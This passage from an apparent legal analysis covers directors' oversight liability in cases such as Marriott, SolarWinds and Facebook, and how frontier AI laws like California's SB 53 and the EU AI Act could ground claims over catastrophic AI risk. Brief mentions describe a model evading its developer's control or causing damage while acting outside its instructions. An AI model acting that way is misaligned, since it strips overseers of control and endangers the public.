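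### Marriott: an important risk and no known lawbreaking

Cybersecurity is harder to classify than mortgage bets, because a company that protects its data badly may be taking a business risk, breaking the law, or both. In July 2014, hackers got into the reservation database of the hotel group Starwood. Marriott bought Starwood for $13 billion in 2016 and discovered the intrusion two years later. The breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and payment card details.

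Marriott's directors ranked cybersecurity as the company's greatest risk for 2016 and its second greatest for 2017. In February 2017 managers told them that Starwood had not required its hotels to follow the card industry's security standards or to use tokenization, which replaces sensitive data, such as card numbers, with substitute symbols. The managers promised to start work on tokenization immediately. The full board next heard about the repairs a year later, and Will (2021), in *Firemen’s Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, admitted that the work was probably too slow.

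Will called cybersecurity "a central compliance risk deserving of board level monitoring at companies across sectors". Marriott sells hotel rooms, so on Will's view a risk can deserve the board's attention because it affects the whole company, even if it has little to do with the main product. That view is useful to a stockholder in a diversified company.

Yet she dismissed the suit. The board had received regular reports on cybersecurity, so the stockholder relied mainly on red flags and had to show that the directors knew Marriott was breaking the law. None of the rules it cited was enough:

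- Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard set the payment card standards, and banks require them by contract. A company that ignores them has not broken a law for that reason alone.
- The Federal Trade Commission Act may require reasonable data security, but the complaint did not show that the directors knew what the regulator expected or that Marriott was falling short.
- State laws require prompt notice when somebody takes customers' data. The board learned of malware in September 2018, but Marriott did not discover that the hackers might have reached personal information until November 19. It told the public eleven days later.
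- Britain's data regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million for violating the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Here an authority had found a violation, but nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors had knowingly allowed it.

The British fine is the most useful of these for thinking about AI. A stockholder who can prove that the company broke a law must still connect the violation to what the directors knew. Will also did not treat the fine's foreign origin as a reason to reject it, which suggests that a breach of European AI law could matter in a Delaware court.

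She added that "Marriott was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator." The hackers had caused the loss, and the directors had at most responded too slowly.

### SolarWinds: mission critical, and still dismissed

All of SolarWinds' revenue came from software for managing computer networks. Its main product, Orion, had deep access to customers' systems. According to the complaint, Russian hackers got into the system for building Orion as early as January 2019 and hid malicious code in its updates, which customers then installed. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and the hackers got into networks at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. After SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares lost almost 40 percent of their value.

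The board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, and neither of the two committees responsible for the subject reported to the board on it. One committee heard a briefing from managers in February 2019 and apparently planned another discussion for January 2020, which never took place. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until November 2019.

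Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the stockholders' suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), though he wrote that cybersecurity "for online service providers, is mission critical". The case therefore involved a central risk, a huge loss and a board that had never discussed cybersecurity, which seems very similar to Blue Bell.

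One difference was that SolarWinds had made some effort. Both committees' charters mentioned cybersecurity, and the 2019 briefing counted as oversight even though little came of it. Glasscock found the committees' conduct "far from ideal", but thought it suggested carelessness, which the company's charter excused. He saw no sign that anyone had told the directors about the password.

The other difference was the law. The stockholders cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on disclosing cyber risks and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on how a company must protect its systems, so how much to spend on keeping criminals out was a business decision.

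Glasscock expressly left open whether the duty of oversight can cover a business risk. He listed three reasons for dismissal: there was no credible claim that the company had broken the law, the company had at least a minimal reporting system, and the directors had not ignored serious enough warnings. Yet people often cite the case as holding that an oversight claim requires a violation of law. Arlen (2025), in *Directors' Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company's Cybersecurity*, reads it that way. Zharov (2023), in *In Search of the Caremark Junction*, likewise argues that a successful claim needs some legal liability or a potential breach of positive law.

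The lack of a legal violation still weakened the stockholders' case considerably. Glasscock wrote that a lack of controls for a particular risk does not by itself prove bad faith, especially when the risk is outside positive law. Directors who never ask about hull inspections required by statute are ignoring something they know the company must do, while directors who never ask about password security may only be doing their jobs badly.

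In May 2023 a three-justice panel of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023). Its short order adopts Glasscock's reasons and adds none, so the question he left open remains unresolved. A few weeks earlier, Laster had remarked in the Walmart case that no oversight claim about cybersecurity had yet survived a motion to dismiss, "although someday it might."

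### The opening for extreme cases

Glasscock could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for failing to monitor a business risk, but he did not describe it. The Safra Center for Ethics suggests that AI might be such a case, because some of its possible harms are extreme.

That suggestion leaves out that the directors' conduct has to be extreme. Glasscock was imagining "bad faith actions of directors", and a disaster can be enormous without anybody acting in bad faith. Suppose a company's scientists tell its board that a new model will probably help somebody kill thousands of people. The directors decide that the launch is worth it and order the scientists to stop writing such memos. Even if no statute forbade the launch, a judge might well find that case extreme enough. If the scientists had instead been wrongly confident that the model was safe, the same number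 of deaths would not make the directors disloyal.

The size of the danger could still help a stockholder indirectly. Under the sliding scale from the Skechers case, a board that did nothing about a known danger of mass casualties would look disloyal. But the court dismissed that case, and no claim about a lawful business risk has yet succeeded on the court's reasoning.

Glasscock was also unsure whether a hack by criminals outside the company is connected closely enough to the board for the directors to be liable. An AI developer could likewise argue that the connection is too weak if a terrorist used its model to design a weapon. The comparison with SolarWinds would be fairly close, because the attackers in that case also turned the company's own product against other people. The argument would be much weaker if a model caused the damage while acting outside its instructions, because there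 might be no criminal to blame.

Arlen offers a way around the problem that does not depend on an extreme case. Even if a company's poor security breaks no law, telling customers that its security is good may break one. If the directors knowingly let those misleading statements continue, a stockholder can point to the legal violation that was missing in SolarWinds. The same could be true of an AI company that assures customers its model cannot help with biological weapons when its own tests suggest otherwise.

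New regulation offers a more direct route to an oversight claim. ACC Docket asks whether the SEC's binding rules on cybersecurity disclosure, which came after the SolarWinds attack, will widen the range of risks that can support such a claim. The new laws on frontier AI may now be widening that range to include catastrophic AI risk.

### What California requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of advanced AI. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The threshold applies only when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical,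 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must:

1. publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models
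2. publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to others
3. send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services
4. report critical safety incidents to that office

The law also protects whistleblowers. Most of its requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

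The most important word in the statute for an oversight claim may be "implement". CalMatters' summary of the bill describes a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework. A large developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it has violated the Act. It also violates the Act if it makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. That overlaps with the route Arlen found.

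The duty to implement could bring a company's own promises close to positive law. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. At Marriott, the card industry's standards did not count as positive law because no law required them. By contrast, an AI developer that writes a voluntary testing standard into its framework and then skips the tests has broken a statute. Clovis was in a similar position once it had agreed a trial protocol with the FDA.

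The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, and the Act applies that limit to each violation. That is a small sum for a very large company, but it understates what is at stake, because the law exists to prevent mass casualties and the main losses to a company that broke it would come from what happened afterwards. Directors could still argue that a law with such small fines cannot be central to a business that earns hundreds of billions of dollars, much as the FedEx directors pointed to the size of their company's settlement.

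A stockholder also has to connect the violation to the company's loss, a requirement Glasscock repeated in SolarWinds. A developer that posts its framework a week late has broken SB 53, but if one of its models later causes a disaster, the delay probably did not contribute to it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's 2025 version dealt with "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Under the terms she announced in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

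Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These could matter more to directors than the fines in any of these state laws. The stockholders in the Marriott and SolarWinds cases had difficulty largely because nobody had told the board about a violation. If an outside auditor found that a company was not following its safety plan, and the finding reached the directors, stockholders could point to that warning. If the board arranged never to see the audits, stockholders could instead claim that it had no reporting system.

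The European Union's AI Act goes further than requiring companies to publish a plan and follow it. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", defined as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's wide reach or because of foreseeable harm that can spread at scale. The harm can be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers much more than catastrophes. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

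Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €400 billion, the maximum would be €12 billion.

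A company can depart from a voluntary commitment without automatically breaking the law. This is true of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives providers a way to show that they comply with the law, and of the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Like the stock exchange's guide in SolarWinds, both could help show in an oversight suit what directors knew about the danger, but neither would establish that the company broke the law.

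### Small AI units and large parents

Under California's Act, a conglomerate's AI division can count as a large frontier developer even if it has little revenue of its own. A frontier developer is large if its revenue "together with its affiliates" exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include the companies that control the developer and those under common control with it. A laboratory that earns $5 million a year would be a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and belonged to a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales.

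The European Act reaches a similar result differently, because its test for systemic risk depends on the model, not the provider's revenue. But the fine could depend on how the group is organized. If the parent company is the provider, the 3 percent applies to turnover from everything it sells. If a subsidiary is the provider, the group's lawyers may argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts.

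The legal duty may fall on the subsidiary, while the stockholder wants to sue the parent's directors. AmerisourceBergen, where a small subsidiary had filled the syringes, suggests that this would not defeat her claim. She would still have to show that the parent's own board had neglected a duty. California's revenue rule makes it harder to argue that the law was not aimed at companies like the parent, but it does not prove that AI is important to the parent's business.

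Congress could weaken this by overriding the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national duty to test models or follow a safety plan, a stockholder could point to a federal violation instead. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, an oversight claim over an American release would again more closely resemble the one in SolarWinds, though the European duties would remain.

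### One disaster, with and without a breach

Suppose the supermarket chain's laboratory publishes a framework under SB 53. In it, the company promises that before every release, outside biologists will test whether the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that it will not release a model that can. A competitor is about to launch a similar product, so managers release a new version without the tests. A customer uses it to make a virus that kills 60 people. Lawsuits and lost business cost the chain $4 billion.

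The company has broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The violation is also clearly linked to the loss, because the missing test was meant to catch this danger. The company could still blame the customer, as Marriott blamed the hackers, but the Act requires a framework partly because people may misuse models, and the company itself broke that duty. Its stockholders would therefore start from a much stronger position than those in SolarWinds.

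Whether the directors are liable depends on what they did. If no committee was responsible for the laboratory's safety and the board never asked for reports, the stockholder has a plausible information-systems claim. If managers told the directors that the biologists had not run the tests and the board approved the launch anyway, she may have a Massey claim. But if the board received a safety report every quarter and managers lied in the last one, the claim against the directors would probably fail. Zharov points out that a company can break an outside law through poor compliance without its directors breaching their duty of good faith. The head of the laboratory would face a greater legal risk than the directors.

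Now suppose the biologists ran every test the framework required and reported that the risk was low, but the customer used a method none of them had thought of. Sixty people still died and the chain still lost $4 billion, even though the company had published its framework, followed it and told the state about the incident on time.

SB 53 does not make it illegal for a model to cause a catastrophe, so the stockholder cannot point to a violation of it. She could look for misleading promises to customers. If the chain also offered the model in Europe, she could argue that it had failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk properly, but the biologists' report would make that difficult. Without a violation, she would need the extreme case that Glasscock left open, and directors who relied on careful outside testing are far from it.

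The difference between the two outcomes gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that promises "appropriate evaluation" is easier to follow than one that promises specific tests. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that every framework must address, and a court might doubt the good faith of directors who approved a deliberately empty plan. But SB 53 still leaves developers a good deal of choice about how demanding their plans are. A law against releasing unreasonably dangerous models would leave them less choice, because a release could be illegal even if the company had kept every promise in its framework.

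## Oversight suits against technology conglomerates

An AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework now violates California law. Meta, then called Facebook, was once in a similar position over privacy. In November 2011 it ended a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation by accepting a consent decree, a binding order that a company agrees to instead of fighting the case. Stockholders later accused its leaders of knowingly letting the company break the decree. Their suit was the first oversight case to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

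### Facebook's privacy order

The decree required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy program and have an outside expert assess it every two years for twenty years. The company also had to give every director a copy of the decree, and the board's audit committee was supposed to monitor compliance. *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation* (Slights, 2019) describes these terms and the scandal that followed. Most news reports date the decree to 2012.

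In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it and shared data about themselves and their friends. Kogan's company reportedly sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that built psychological profiles of American voters. When Facebook found out in 2015, it blocked the app and accepted written assurances that everyone had deleted the data. It did not audit the breach or tell the FTC. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data, which covered about 87 million users. That July, Facebook's shares fell 19 percent in one day and stockholders lost about $120 billion.

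A labor union's general fund had already demanded the board's papers under section 220. Facebook produced 1,694 pages, but 1,612 of them contained little more than a title. It argued that its privacy system was adequate and that outsiders had found a way around it. In May 2019 Slights ordered it to produce more. The fund needed only "some evidence" of possible wrongdoing, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. He stressed that he was not ruling that anyone at Facebook had done wrong.

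Slights relied heavily on the decree. He wrote that it bound Facebook "much like positive law", and that Delaware courts are more receptive to claims about neglected legal duties than to claims about business risk. The directors were also supposed to receive copies, which was some evidence that they knew what the company had to do. Slights ruled a few weeks before the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand*, and he did not need the concept of mission-critical risk to reach his result.

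An information-systems claim would have been difficult because Facebook had some kind of reporting system. Outside assessors had approved its privacy program three times, and in 2017 its staff found 370,000 apps that did not comply with its rules. The stockholders had a better argument that Facebook's leaders knew the company was breaking the decree. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty for violating it, which also gave the stockholders a definite loss to sue over.

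The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) describes three counts in the plaintiffs' complaint. The first, which resembles a Massey claim, alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and a vice president had let Facebook violate the decree. The second was a red-flags claim against Zuckerberg, Sandberg and nine other directors. The third accused Zuckerberg and seven other directors of selling shares while they had inside information.

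On May 10, 2023, two weeks after his main ruling on Walmart, Laster allowed the first two counts to proceed but dismissed the insider-trading count against everyone except Zuckerberg. He found that demand on the board would have been futile because many of the directors had close ties to Zuckerberg and might not have been willing to confront him. Assuming the allegations were true, he described the alleged wrongdoing as "on a truly colossal scale", according to SecurityWeek's *Delaware Judge Refuses to Dismiss Facebook Shareholder Suit Over User Data Privacy*.

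Laster gave the ruling by telephone, and news reports of it do not mention him calling privacy mission critical. They quote him describing Facebook as an "information bank and broker" that shared users' data in return for advertising money. If that description was right, the violations were part of the company's business model and its leaders could hardly have missed them, whereas FedEx's directors could plausibly have overlooked a few illegal cartons among millions of packages.

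The stockholders then obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. The trial began before Chancellor McCormick on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg testified. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), the stockholders originally sought at least $7 billion and accused the board of agreeing to the FTC penalty to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability.

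Insurers are paying the $190 million, which goes to Meta after lawyers' fees. Meta also agreed to adopt a code of conduct for directors that covers conflicts of interest and legal compliance (Insurance Journal, 2025). KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the board also agreed to change its policies on insider trading and whistleblowers. McCormick approved the settlement in April 2026.

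The payment is about 4 percent of the FTC penalty, and Walmart's settlement recovered a similar share of what it had paid over opioids. But a settlement sets no legal precedent, and the parties may have chosen the figure for reasons unrelated to the strength of the claims, such as how much insurance the directors had. McCormick never decided whether the directors knew that Facebook was breaking the decree, so the only rulings on their conduct are Slights's order to produce documents and Laster's refusal to dismiss.

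### Alphabet's antitrust settlement

In 2021 two stockholders sued directors and officers of Alphabet in federal court in California. According to Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*, they claimed that the defendants had breached their duties by exposing the company to antitrust investigations and lawsuits over alleged misconduct in advertising, search, the Google Play app store and other areas. Because Alphabet was a Delaware corporation, Delaware law governed its directors' duties even in a California court.

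The parties in the Alphabet suit announced a settlement in May 2025, reportedly worth $500 million. Alphabet promised to spend that amount of its own money on compliance over ten years, and neither the defendants nor their insurers had to pay that sum to the company. Meta's settlement, by contrast, brought money into the company.

In her *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the $500 million was a total, not an addition to what Alphabet already spent, and asked how much the company had already planned to spend. Alphabet conceded in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the figure was a minimum and explained that it did not track all its compliance spending centrally. At a hearing the following week, Lin compared the promise to guaranteeing her teenage son a $15 allowance after years of giving him $20 (*Prelim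 Settlement Approval Hearing Transcript* (2025)).

The changes to Alphabet's organization are easier to value:

- A new board committee took over risk and compliance, which had been the job of the audit and compliance committee.
- A committee of senior vice presidents deals with regulatory issues and reports to chief executive Sundar Pichai (Insurance Journal (2025)).
- A third committee, made up of product managers and internal experts, works inside Google's product teams. According to PhoneArena's *Google settles a major antitrust lawsuit*, the reforms must last at least four years.

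Lin gave the settlement final approval on September 30, 2025, but awarded the stockholders' lawyers $37 million in fees, less than half of the $80 million they wanted (Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*). Her court kept the power to enforce the settlement (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025). Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide whether the directors had neglected antitrust law or how central antitrust risk was to Alphabet.

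The new committee could still protect the directors in a later suit about AI, as Boeing's safety committee helped its directors in 2026. If Alphabet's committee regularly hears whether the company is complying with AI safety laws, an information-systems claim about those laws will be hard to bring. But if the committee spends its time on antitrust and privacy, it may help the directors no more than Boeing's general risk process helped its directors after the 737 MAX crashes.

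### Child safety at Meta

In March 2023, investors led by the Employees' Retirement System of the State of Rhode Island (2023) sued Meta's directors and officers in the Delaware Court of Chancery, alleging that they had failed to address sex trafficking and child exploitation on the company's platforms (Insurance Journal, *Zuckerberg, Meta Are Sued for Failing to Address Sex Trafficking, Child Exploitation*, 2023).

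Meta asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had suffered no corporate trauma and that the investors were speculating about future losses. The investors answered that media reports about the abuse had already caused Meta's share price to fall sharply, and that the company had suffered damage to its reputation and "massive legal defense costs" (Fortune (2024)). In June 2024 the court paused the case until related suits in Texas and California were over (Montgomery (2024), *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*). No later ruling is known, so it remains open whether child safety is mission critical at Meta.

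The dispute about trauma matters for AI because a stockholder might sue before any catastrophe has happened. If she sued Alphabet over what a future model might do, she would face a stronger form of Meta's objection, because she might be unable to point to legal costs or a fall in the share price. Oversight suits usually compensate a company for a loss, so they are poorly suited to preventing the first disaster.

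Meta's position has since become much harder to defend. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta for unfair practices, and in August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million in a related public nuisance case about child safety. Later that month it agreed to settle claims by 29 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and misled the public about safety. International Business Times' *Meta Settles State Lawsuits Over Facebook, Instagram Child Addiction Claims* puts the cost at at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It could rise to $17.1 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections.

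Nairametrics' *Meta agrees to pay up to $16.7 billion* (2026) gives a slightly lower total and reports that the settlement needed a judge's approval and that Meta admitted no violation. An independent auditor would check whether Meta was complying. If the auditor later warned the board that Meta was breaking the agreement, stockholders would be in much the same position as Facebook's stockholders after the FTC decree.

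These sums may help the Rhode Island fund less than they seem to. The states sued over addictive design and children's personal data, while the fund's suit is about trafficking and sexual exploitation. Meta could argue that most of the money is unrelated to the failures the fund alleges, much as Walgreens's directors argued that other legal violations were not warnings about insulin billing.

Matt Eisner, a Meta stockholder, filed a suit in federal court in California on November 17, 2026, that relies directly on the settlement. *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* (Berg, 2026) reports that he accuses Meta's leaders of ignoring predators and deliberately designing its platforms to addict teenagers. He also claims that misleading statements about child safety inflated Meta's share price, so the company overpaid when it bought back shares, according to *Mark Zuckerberg,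 dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (Playtech, 2026). A judge dismissed a similar suit of his in October 2024 because he had not adequately shown that the alleged omissions caused an economic loss. No ruling on the new suit is known.

### Main business or prior order?

The privacy and competition problems were both in the companies' main businesses. Facebook made money by using personal data to sell advertising, and the Alphabet suit concerned search and advertising. This fits the idea that courts take oversight claims more seriously when a risk is central to the company, but it is weak evidence because Alphabet settled and Facebook had also broken a federal order.

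The decree probably helped the plaintiffs more than the importance of the business did. If Facebook had violated the decree only through a small unit that made virtual reality headsets, the decree would still have bound the company, its directors would still have been entitled to a copy, and most of Slights's reasoning would still apply. Without the decree, even if Facebook had shared the same data through its main platform, stockholders would have needed to find another law that the directors knew the company was breaking, which the Marriott stockholder could not do.

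The importance of the business still helped the stockholders prove that the company's leaders knew what was happening. Documents released by a British parliamentary committee suggested that Zuckerberg himself had thought of the plan to make money from access to users' data. A chief executive is much more likely to design the main source of revenue than the billing software for headsets. If the case had concerned a minor unit, the stockholders would have needed other evidence of the leaders' knowledge.

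A suit can fail even when it is connected with the company's main business. In March 2021 a federal court in California dismissed *Ocegueda v. Zuckerberg*, a derivative suit over a lack of diversity at Facebook and alleged discrimination in its advertising and hiring (Skadden (2021)). Advertising was as central to Facebook's business in this case as in the privacy case.

A regulator's order also helps stockholders only if the regulator had the power to make it. The biotechnology company Illumina completed an acquisition despite a European Commission order to wait. The Commission fined it about €432 million, but the European Union's highest court later ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction. On October 30, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the stockholders' Massey claim because Illumina could not have broken a law that did not apply to it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court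 Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) notes that the directors had also taken extensive legal advice and believed the order was invalid.

American AI developers could make similar arguments about European rules if their lawyers had advised that a duty in the AI Act did not cover a particular model. Such an argument was harder for Facebook's directors to make because the company had agreed to the decree.

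The record of oversight claims against the boards of Amazon and Microsoft is less clear, and the cases about Meta and Alphabet are only a rough guide to those two companies. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts may find Delaware rulings persuasive but do not have to follow them. At either company, a stockholder who could show that the company had violated a government order would probably start from a stronger position than one who could show only that AI was important to the business.

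### Suits about AI

In November 2026 a stockholder filed a derivative suit in federal court in California over Alphabet's use of AI. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, says the claim concerns copyright and biometric information. The board has allegedly ignored warnings that Google is misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, and the company now faces many costly lawsuits as a result. The case is at its first stage, with no known rulings.

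This suit might produce a ruling on how closely Alphabet's board must follow what its AI developers do, although it does not concern catastrophic AI risk. However, a judge could treat the subject as compliance with copyright law, which Google faced long before it built its current models, and say nothing about AI in particular. The plaintiff has an advantage over a stockholder worried about a future catastrophe, because the lawsuits already exist and can serve as both warnings and evidence of loss.

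No known derivative suit concerns catastrophic AI risk at any of the four companies. Stockholders may have demanded documents on the subject, but a company can answer such a demand privately, so the public may hear of it only if the parties go to court.

On November 12, 2026, a coalition of nonprofit groups sued Google and Meta, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, over catastrophic risk. The groups want a California state court to block the companies from developing AI models that, they argue, nobody can reliably control. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups rely partly on AI executives' own warnings. The groups are not suing on behalf of the companies, so the court need not decide whether any director breached a duty of oversight.

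The nonprofits' suit could still become evidence in a later oversight case, since the directors of Alphabet and Meta will find it hard to say that nobody had raised the danger with them. But an opponent's general accusation is a weak red flag. In the 2026 Boeing case, even internal company reports did not count as warnings when they did not identify what was wrong. A claim that all advanced AI is uncontrollable likewise gives directors little information about what their own company has failed to do.

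Buying shares would not let someone bring the nonprofits' case either. James McRitchie, a stockholder activist, argued that Meta's directors should consider how its platforms harm society, because those harms reduce the value of the other companies its stockholders own. Laster dismissed his suit in April 2024, concluding that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular corporation (ABC News, *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*). If a Google model helped cause a pandemic that halved the value of every other company in a pension fund's portfolio, the fund could not use those losses to show that Alphabet's directors had failed in their duties. It would have to show that they had acted in bad faith toward Alphabet.

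## How much frontier AI matters to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

A stockholder who blamed Alphabet's directors for an AI disaster would have to explain how important frontier AI is to the company, and its accounts support very different answers. About half of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026 came from Google Search and related services, and none of its main revenue lines covers AI alone. But it spent $51.4 billion that quarter on data centers and other capital projects, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

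| Company | State of incorporation | Main divisions in its accounts | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Where its advanced models come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Delaware | Google Services; Google Cloud; Other Bets | $195 billion to $205 billion | Its own central research group |
| Microsoft | Washington | Agents and Infra; Devices and Consumer | About $170 billion | OpenAI and other partners, and its own staff |
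| Meta | Delaware | Social apps and advertising; headsets and glasses | Up to $145 billion | Its own staff |
| Amazon | Delaware | North American retail; international retail; cloud computing | About $220 billion | Its own staff, and Anthropic |

The spending figures cover all buildings and equipment, not only what the companies use for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses. In July, Microsoft forecast spending of $175 billion, but it lowered the forecast in October because some deliveries were late, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026).

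### Microsoft and Washington law

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation, and Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists Washington. Amazon and Meta have long been Delaware corporations, and neither is known to have reincorporated elsewhere. Delaware's oversight rulings therefore apply directly to the boards of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, while Microsoft's directors owe their duties under Washington law.

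In 2009 the Washington Supreme Court adopted Delaware's approach to demand futility in a case about F5 Networks. But the ruling did not settle what directors have to oversee, and the court is not known to have adopted the idea of a mission-critical risk.

Few judges anywhere would excuse directors who knew that their company was breaking the law and let it continue. More debatably, the Delaware court in *Marchand* inferred bad faith from a board's silence because the subject was so important. A Washington court could recognize a duty of oversight and still refuse to draw that inference. Microsoft's stockholders would then need more direct evidence of what the directors knew, much as FedEx's stockholder did.

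### Why the measures disagree

In April 2026 Microsoft announced that its AI business had passed an annual run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $37 billion, up 123 percent in a year. Microsoft's total revenue was $331.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarizes company filings, so AI brought in roughly 11 percent. That is not far above the minimum share of Walmart's revenue that came from the division that includes its pharmacies.

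AI looks much more important when measured by spending, partly because spending comes before revenue. Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, almost half its revenue, according to figures in CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Microsoft warned investors in its annual report that it was investing in AI and cloud services "in advance of fully developed revenue streams" and might not earn the returns it expected.

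AI also helps earn revenue that the accounts don't label as AI. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth* reported in 2025 that Google had rapidly built its Gemini model into search. If Gemini helps answer a search and the user clicks on an advertisement, the payment counts as search revenue. Chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI investments with an increase in searches, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Microsoft includes its AI assistant, Copilot, in its Microsoft 365 business, along with Word and Excel. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July.

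Google Cloud made up 24 percent of Alphabet's revenue in the September quarter, but it supplied $15.6 billion of the $25.2 billion increase over the previous year, according to Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026). A judge weighing its importance to the company would put it well behind advertising based on current sales, but first based on growth.

Spending on data centers can also make a company's own models look more important than they are, because data centers also store spreadsheets and run payroll software for cloud customers, and run models that other developers have trained. By late 2025 Google had a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Anthropic with specialized AI chips. A court could treat that deal as evidence that AI computing is important to Alphabet, but not as evidence of how important Gemini is.

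#### Drawing the lines between segments

*Boeing* left open whether a business must be dominant before its safety risks become mission critical for the parent. If it must be, the answer could depend heavily on how a company divides its business into segments in its accounts. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft had three segments: Productivity and Business Processes, Intelligent Cloud, and More Personal Computing. In October it switched to two. The larger is Agents and Infra, agents being AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It brought in $76.8 billion that quarter, or 83 percent of revenue, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*.

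Putting most of its revenue under an AI heading did not make Microsoft more dependent on AI, though a stockholder could now cite that heading. The segment includes $27.8 billion from Microsoft 365 cloud subscriptions and $8.4 billion from traditional software licenses. Azure, the cloud computing service, brought in $33.2 billion, but much of what customers do on Azure has nothing to do with frontier models.

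The calculation is even harder for Alphabet, which develops its frontier models in a central group that supports its businesses and is outside its three segments. Because the group has no segment revenue to compare with the company's total, a court could not calculate a ratio like the one in the FedEx case.

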